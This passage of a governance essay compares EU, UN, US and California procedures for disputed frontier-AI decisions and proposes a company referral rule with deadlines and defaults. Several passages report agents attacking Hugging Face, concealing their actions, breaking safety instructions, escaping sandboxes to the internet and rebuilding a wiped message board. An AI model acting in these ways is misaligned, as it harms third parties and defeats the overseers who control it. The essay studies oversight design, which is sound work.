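This procedure applies only to AI systems that national authorities supervise. The Commission alone supervises general-purpose models, so a government worried about a frontier model can raise it at the AI Board but cannot make the Commission act. Governments had some say over the alert procedure, because the Commission put its draft to a committee of national officials like the one that deadlocked over glyphosate.

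### Forty experts at the United Nations

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has even less power. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) gave it 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity for three years, and called for annual reports that are "policy-relevant but non‑prescriptive". Its co-chairs can discuss its work with the General Assembly up to twice a year, and it presents its annual report at a conference called the Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

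That founding resolution contains no voting rule or right to record a dissent. It also names nobody to whom the UN panel could refer a disagreement for a binding decision. The United Nations' *FAQ* confirms that neither the panel nor the Global Dialogue is a regulatory body.

Negotiators accepted some of this to reach an agreement. Tony Oweke, who had represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, describes the talks in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Developing countries wanted governments to have a loose link to the panel for guidance, and richer countries opposed anything that might let governments influence it. They could not agree on detailed principles, so they adopted a vague resolution and left the panel's leaders to write the panel's rules. Governments approve the summaries of the UN's climate panel, which can make those summaries slow and political.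 The AI panel's findings don't need government approval, but nobody outside the panel can settle disputes among its members.

The UN Scientific Panel on AI's preliminary report, in July 2026, did little to show how the panel settles disagreements. In *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) object that the report included only the statement that "no member endorses every point" and did not explain how the panel decides on content without consensus. Readers cannot tell whether 39 of the 40 members support a finding or only 21. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative had suggested both votes and notes of dissent, but the resolution establishing the panel adopted neither. Yoshua Bengio, who has final say over the International AI Safety Report, also co-chairs the UN panel, but the resolution does not give him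 the same power on the panel.

### The brief on the Hugging Face attack

On 21 September 2026 the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first short brief, about the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. In its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel drew the immediate lesson that OpenAI's safeguards had lacked basic cybersecurity. It also drew a more worrying lesson, that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they have done. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it did not think that stopping this attack showed people could control more capable agents.

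The brief listed failures in "network isolation, credential handling, monitoring, and response", as quoted in Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*.

Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, think the panel emphasized the wrong thing. In their view, OpenAI gave its agents a fixed goal and weak limits, and the agents did what anyone should have expected. They argue that the panel shifted blame away from the company by describing the agents as if they had motives, and that existing liability law gives governments grounds to act.

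The panel did acknowledge the poor security, so the two sides are closer than the critics' title suggests. But if the panel is right, developers need better ways to train and control agents, while the critics would start by making the companies pay for the damage. Some of the 40 members may well agree with the critics, but the founding resolution gives them no right to say so in the brief. Oweke adds that such briefs get less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports, which makes a record of dissent more useful.

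The resolution did not require OpenAI to answer the panel. Governments responded instead. On the same day, 22 countries adopted a declaration that AI must stay under human control and indicated that the world needs an independent supervisory body, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, noted a call to explore an institution that could set standards, make verification possible and convene countries when AI passes certain capability levels.

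An institution like that might eventually become the higher authority that the UN panel lacks, but the United States is unlikely to help create it. The Inquirer reported that an American representative had already said "We will not cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian governments might influence. American companies built most of the leading models, so an international body would struggle to enforce its decisions without American support.

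### A confidential review in Washington

President Trump's approach relies on companies' cooperation. On 2 June 2026 he signed an executive order on advanced AI that created a voluntary review of models before release, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*. The order gives a central role to the National Security Agency, which specialises in electronic intelligence (Breaking Defense, *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*, 2026).

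The order asks companies to give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. Taking part is voluntary and a company need not wait for the reviewers' approval, so the order does not impose a standstill. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the government had finished its rules for the review by early August but still kept them confidential. Nobody has to publish the results or even reveal which companies took part. Sam Altman said OpenAI had submitted GPT-6 Astra and called the process "productive".

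In a private review, government experts can discuss a dangerous weakness without revealing it to hackers, and a company may share more if it does not expect its answers to appear in the press. But if the reviewers had opposed Astra's release and OpenAI had gone ahead, the public might never have known, whereas the UN panel at least publishes its warnings.

### What the White House accord leaves to directors

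On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding".

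Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of checks that the companies accepted. Each company will monitor its models for dangerous abilities, and an internal team will check that the monitoring works. An outside auditor or evaluator will then assess the controls and the monitoring. Finally, an independent committee of the company's directors will receive reports from the internal team and the auditor, and make sure the company fixes the problems they identify.

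Suppose the auditor finds that the company's monitoring misses a third of its agents' attempts to reach the internet, and the safety team replies that the test was unrealistic. The auditor can report this to the committee. The directors should require a repair if they agree with the auditor, but if they believe the safety team, they can conclude that nothing needs fixing, and the auditor has nobody else to turn to under the accord.

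So the accord creates a referral, but the referral goes no further than the company. As Business Standard and Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* describe the text, it sets no deadline for the committee and does not hold back a release in the meantime. The auditor also judges only whether the controls work, not whether the company should release the model. The government does not appoint a common auditor, so a company could presumably replace one it found too strict.

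*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." This summary is a little harsh, since a committee that hears directly from an auditor depends less on what the chief executive chooses to tell it. Voluntary arrangements can also become law later. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that banking supervision began by agreement among the banks. The accord's signatories acknowledged that governments might one day make these measures law. Trump said he was considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety, but did not explain how it would work. If it could hear an auditor's complaint against a company's directors, it would fill the largest gap in the accord.

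### California's channel for employees

California's frontier AI law, adopted in September 2025, requires large developers to let staff who work on serious safety risks report grave dangers anonymously within the company. The developer must update the person who made the report each month on what it is doing in response, and share reports and its responses with its directors at least once a quarter.

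This would help a safety researcher whose manager ignores her, since the manager cannot keep the report from the directors indefinitely. But the law does not require the directors to rule on the report, and the company could release the model before they read it.

### How the procedures compare

| Procedure | Trigger | Recipient | Standstill | Deadline | Default outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
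| EU qualified alert | 31 of 60 experts | AI Office | None | Two weeks from a complete alert | None stated, so the model stays available |
| EU dispute between countries | One country's authority objects to another's restriction | European Commission | The restriction can stay in force | Six months, or 60 days for banned practices | None stated if the Commission is late |
| UN panel | None | None | None | None | The developer carries on |
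| US pre-release review | A company volunteers its model | Federal government | None | Access up to 30 days before release | The company can release the model |
| White House accord | Auditor or internal team reports a problem | Committee of the company's directors | None | None | None stated |
| California's 2025 law | A safety employee reports a danger | The company, then its directors | None | Directors informed every quarter | None stated |

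The timing of these procedures matters as well as their strength. The American review happens before release, when a company could still change its plans, but it cannot force a change. A European alert can lead to an order to withdraw a model, but it may well come after release, which is too late if the company has published the weights.

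## A referral rule for frontier AI decisions

Six council members who oppose a release cannot count on a public body to hear them in time, and few companies promise them a hearing. A company that wants to guarantee a hearing has to write its own rule, and it can borrow parts from three published designs.

### Three published designs

Schuett and colleagues list options instead of recommending one design. The most important choice here is whether the ethics board's decisions bind the company. If the board is a team inside the company, binding decisions are very hard to arrange, and senior managers can disband the team. A board that is a separate legal entity can sign a contract that obliges the company to follow its decisions. But the worst legal consequence of breaking that contract is having to pay for the breach, so a company with enough at stake might release the model and pay. Schuett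 and colleagues also expect many companies to oppose such a powerful board.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) goes much further, but for a hypothetical project in which the US government builds AGI itself. An act of Congress would give a civilian board of technical experts the power to approve or refuse the project's main steps. Before training a model, using it internally or giving it more access, the technical team would have to present a *safety case*, a structured, evidence-backed argument that the step is safe enough. The board would need a supermajority to approve the step, but only a simple majority for decisions that are easy to undo, such as adopting a new test.

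Any member of staff could also halt a training run immediately by telling one designated colleague. That colleague would have no contact with the model while on duty, in case it had learned to manipulate people. Staff could raise less urgent objections through a *dissent channel*, where a panel of three would try to resolve them. A representative could speak for the objector to keep her anonymous, and she could appeal.

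Rosenbacke and colleagues propose escalation from a named executive to the directors and then to an independent body. They also want a supervisor inside the company who does not report to the chief executive. The supervisor could stop a short list of actions: starting a very large training run, releasing a very capable model, or letting agents operate outside a closed test environment. The proposal also includes a short emergency stop and a fast appeal.

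Rosenbacke and colleagues give no figures for the ladder's time limits. In their outline, the independent body at the top of the ladder judges whether companies have properly explained who can stop their systems and publishes its verdict, but it cannot stop anything itself. A dispute could therefore reach a body with no clear power to settle it. They leave the detailed rules to a later contract, so this is a gap in an unfinished design.

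| | Schuett and colleagues | Hastings-Woodhouse | Rosenbacke and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting | One AI company | A US government project | Several companies under a contract |
| Who can object | The ethics board | Any staff member, or the board | The supervisor |
| Who has the last word | The company, unless a contract says otherwise | The board | Unclear |
| Vote needed | Left open | Supermajority for steps that are hard to reverse | Left open |
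| If nobody agrees | Left open | The step does not go ahead | Not stated |

A company can copy the safety case, the higher majority for irreversible steps and the list of actions that someone may stop, although it cannot give its council the legal force of an act of Congress.

### The 6 to 3 vote under a full rule

Suppose the chief executive wants to release the model through the company's own servers. Every number in this rule is illustrative.

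1. *Day 0, the vote.* The chief executive gives the council her release plan and the test results. Six of the nine members object. A standstill begins, and nobody may make the model available outside the company, under any name or through any partner.

2. *Days 1 to 3, consultation.* The six name the missing test and say what result would satisfy them. The chief executive answers in writing, and the council votes again on day 3. If she has not answered by then, her silence counts as a refusal. The dispute goes further only if at least five members still object.

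3. *Day 4, the joint file.* The council's secretary sends the file to the higher authority. It contains the facts that both sides accept, the full test results, the objection and the answer. It also contains the reasons of the three members who favour release.

4. *Days 5 to 18, the decision.* The higher authority is a committee of five directors whom the chief executive did not choose and cannot remove. They hear her and one of the six, and can consult an expert whom neither side picked. Any three of them can allow the release, refuse it or attach conditions.

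5. *Day 18, the default outcome.* If no three directors agree, the company may not release the model. The committee must publish the fact that it failed to decide. The chief executive can apply again as soon as she has new evidence or a different plan.

If the missing test takes ten days, the company can run it during the referral and the directors will have the result before they rule. If it takes six weeks, they have to decide whether to wait for the result.

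The delay is modest if referrals are rare. In the earlier example, with six objections and two referrals among 40 decisions a year, six releases wait three days each, and two of them wait up to 15 days more. That is at most 48 days of delay in a year, and the other 34 decisions are not delayed.

### Why silence should block a release

The default outcome should be whichever mistake costs less on average. With *q*, *H* and *B* as in the referral formula, silence should block the release if

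*q* × *H* > (1 − *q*) × *B*, or *q* > *B*/(*H* + *B*).

With the same invented costs of $100 million for a bad release (*H*) and $20 million for a needless refusal (*B*), the threshold is 17%. If one release in ten is a mistake and members judge independently, the 6 to 3 vote raises the chance that this release is a mistake (*q*) to 59%, well above the threshold. If their judgments are strongly correlated, *q* is only 16%, and the two defaults have almost the same expected cost.

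Publishing the model's weights is a much easier case. If a mistake would cost $1 billion, the threshold falls to 2%, so silence should block publication even when the council's vote is weak evidence.

### Restarting a paused training run

Suppose the company has paused a training run because its agents escaped from a test environment. The chief executive wants to restart the run, and the council again votes 6 to 3 against.

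OpenAI faced a similar decision in autumn 2026, after one of its research models gained limited access to the internet. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the company had teams of agents look for ways out of its restricted environments. The agents found several, including routes to the live internet, and OpenAI made repairs and resumed training on 1 October. The pause lasted 11 days, a week less than the 18-day procedure would have taken. A seven-day deadline seems more suitable, especially since the company and the council can agree on repairs while the run is paused.

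The directors need evidence that the repairs work. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that, during the events that led to the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI rebuilt a service its agents had been misusing and wiped their message board, but the agents built a new board within days of the evaluations restarting. An outside check would help, but companies do not always wait for one. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that an earlier review by METR and Redwood Research had found other weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system. OpenAI told them it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes by 22 October. OpenAI did not announce that it had resumed training until 23 October, three weeks after it did so, so outsiders had no chance to object beforehand.

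If the directors miss the deadline, the default should be to keep the large run paused but let smaller experiments continue under the tighter controls. A ban on all training would stop the experiments that could show whether the repairs work. Anthropic made a similar distinction when it delayed its next model. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that smaller-scale research continued, and that Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its security by January. Anthropic judges its own progress in that case, whereas a referral rule would have someone else judge it.

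### Shutting down a misbehaving agent

Suppose an agent that handles orders for a customer starts probing another company's network. The council wants to shut it down, but the chief executive thinks engineers can correct it while it runs. If the company applied the release rule literally and delayed the shutdown until the directors ruled, the agent could keep running for 18 days.

Nine part-time members cannot meet quickly enough to decide whether to shut down an agent. The engineer on duty should be able to shut it down alone, and any debate should take place while it is off. One director on call could have 24 hours to decide whether to turn it back on, and it would stay off if she did not decide.

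The published designs are less cautious on this point. Rosenbacke and colleagues want an emergency stop that only the independent body can extend, so presumably it lapses if that body does nothing. Hastings-Woodhouse would require approval from more senior people the longer a halt to training lasts, partly because an employee might sabotage the project by claiming a safety concern. She would also require a supermajority to resume training after a pause, and it is unclear how that fits with needing approval to continue a halt. A stop that expires limits sabotage, but it also lets a misbehaving agent restart if the senior person who could extend the stop is asleep.

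Keeping the agent off can also be unsafe. If a hospital relies on it to direct ambulances, a shutdown could hurt people within minutes. The company should therefore agree with such customers on a manual substitute before they start using the agent.

These figures, again illustrative, bring the cases together.

| Disputed decision | What stands still | Time for the higher authority to decide | If nobody decides |
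|---|---|---|---|
| Release on the company's servers | Any outside access | 14 days | No release |
| Publication of weights | Publication or transfer to anyone outside | 30 days | No publication |
| Restart of a paused run | The large run | 7 days | The large run stays paused, and small experiments continue |
| Shutdown of an agent | The agent | 24 hours | The agent stays off |

### A rival releases first

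On day 6 a competitor releases a similar model, and the chief executive asks the directors to lift the standstill. If the lost sales triple the cost of a needless refusal to $60 million, the threshold rises from 17% to 38%, and a 59% chance of a mistake still justifies holding the model back. But if the rival's model already gives attackers most of the same help, a second bad release might do only $40 million of extra harm. The threshold would then be 60%, so a 59% chance of a mistake would narrowly justify release.

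The rule should therefore let the directors decide early, say within five days, but not let the chief executive end the standstill on her own, because she could cite a rival as a reason to end it almost every month. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that binding stops take effect only once a set number of companies have signed up, which would protect the first company to agree but might delay the stops indefinitely. Grande (2026) reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* that the leaders of both companies have asked for stricter rules on advanced AI while pointing to their own voluntary pauses. A law would deal with rivals better than any company's own rule.

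### Too many referrals

If the directors hear one dispute at a time and take 14 days over each, they can hear 26 a year. They can easily handle two referrals from 40 decisions a year. But if AI speeds up the company's work tenfold, there will be 400 decisions and 20 referrals a year, and if several referrals arrive together, some will miss their deadlines. Since a release is blocked when the directors don't respond, council members could also stop a product by objecting to everything.

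Meta's Oversight Board avoids overload by hearing only the appeals it expects to have the biggest lasting effect. An article reposted by The Living Library quotes a call for the board to have more members, or more research support and faster procedures for urgent cases. Selecting cases works for Meta because its own decision stands in any case the board doesn't hear. Under a rule that treats the directors' silence as a refusal to release, every case they didn't select would stay blocked.

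One solution is to let the council keep at most three referrals open at once, so that it has to choose which releases to refer. The chief executive could go ahead with any other release after publishing her reasons. Referrals about publishing weights or restarting paused runs should not count towards the limit.

### A packed council

A chief executive could fill all nine seats with friends and never face the five objections that trigger a referral. Having outsiders appoint members and protecting members from dismissal make this harder, and a record of past votes would help reveal it. If an honest council would oppose 15% of decisions, and its votes on different decisions are unrelated, the chance that it opposes none of 40 is about one in 670. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an ancient precedent for treating unanimity as suspicious, a rule in the Talmud that acquitted a defendant if every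 judge found him guilty.

The company also needs a way for objections to reach the directors without going through the council. The dissent channel that Hastings-Woodhouse describes would let one engineer take a technical objection to three reviewers, and the company could require the reviewers to send it to the directors if they agreed with her.

Packing can also happen during a dispute. If the chief executive adds four friendly members after the first vote, the six objectors are no longer a majority, because a majority of 13 is seven. Only the members who held seats on day 0 should therefore decide that dispute.

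### Leaked secrets

The joint file may describe exactly how to misuse the model, and nine council members, five directors and an expert would read it. The company can keep the most dangerous pages in a secure room and publish only the vote, the decision and a summary of the reasons. Rosenbacke and colleagues sensibly allow a record's contents to be kept secret, but never its existence.

The chief executive might use secrecy as an excuse to withhold results. The default outcome helps here, because she cannot release the model if the directors cannot decide without those results. The deadline should therefore be counted from the day of the vote, not from the day she completes the file. If something leaks, the referral should continue, and someone outside her control should investigate.

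### The same people at both levels

If three of the five directors also sit on the council and voted against release, the outcome of the referral is already decided. Nobody who voted on the council should vote again on the referral. The company should name two outside substitutes in advance, so that these exclusions don't leave the committee too small to decide.

Someone can influence a review panel without sitting on it. According to Stokel-Walker's *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026), Anthropic's founders kept 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters when its shares began trading in November 2026. The chief executive is one of those founders, so directors appointed by the Long-Term Benefit Trust would be better placed to hear a dispute with him than directors who owed their seats to the founders' votes. Yoshino and Lemos say that the trust's appointees already hold a majority on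 the board, but also that the agreement governing the trust is not public. An objector therefore could not easily check how independent those appointees were.

### Would advice and a waiting period do as well?

Supporters of purely advisory councils can fairly object that this rule rewards directors for doing nothing. People will blame a director who approves a release that goes wrong, but few will notice if he lets the deadline pass and the model stays unreleased. Stanford Law School's essay warned about organisations in which nobody has the authority or incentive to say yes, and a default of no release could create that problem.

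They could propose a simpler rule. The chief executive publishes her reasons, waits 14 days and then releases the model unless the directors stop her. The directors, who can already overrule her, get the same information and the same amount of time. One person remains responsible, and a good product can still be released if the directors do not respond.

This is a good alternative for a model that the company can switch off. By the sums above, it does slightly better if the council's errors are strongly correlated and no better if they are independent. It is much worse for releasing weights, because the release would go ahead if the committee failed to meet, and nobody could undo it. It also makes it easy for directors to avoid taking a position, so a company that chose it should at least make them record that they had read the file.

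### Why not give the council a veto?

Supporters of a veto will object that the directors gain if the model sells, while much of the harm from a bad release would fall on people who own no shares. Sahoo and colleagues, writing about military uses of AI, want the people exposed to the consequences to hold binding power, with votes equal to those of technical experts.

The rule can partly meet this objection. For the publication of weights, it could require the directors to match the council's majority, as in the contract that Schuett and colleagues describe, so four of the five directors would have to vote for publication. They could still overrule the council if its objection were clearly mistaken.

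Requiring four votes instead of three makes no difference, though, if all five directors want the revenue. In that case, only a higher authority outside the company would help. According to UA.News, Amodei has proposed a federal law that would let a regulator ban the release of a model that proved too dangerous. Without such a law, a company could sign a contract that refers disputes over weights to an outside panel and sets the penalty for ignoring the panel higher than the profit the company expects from publishing them.
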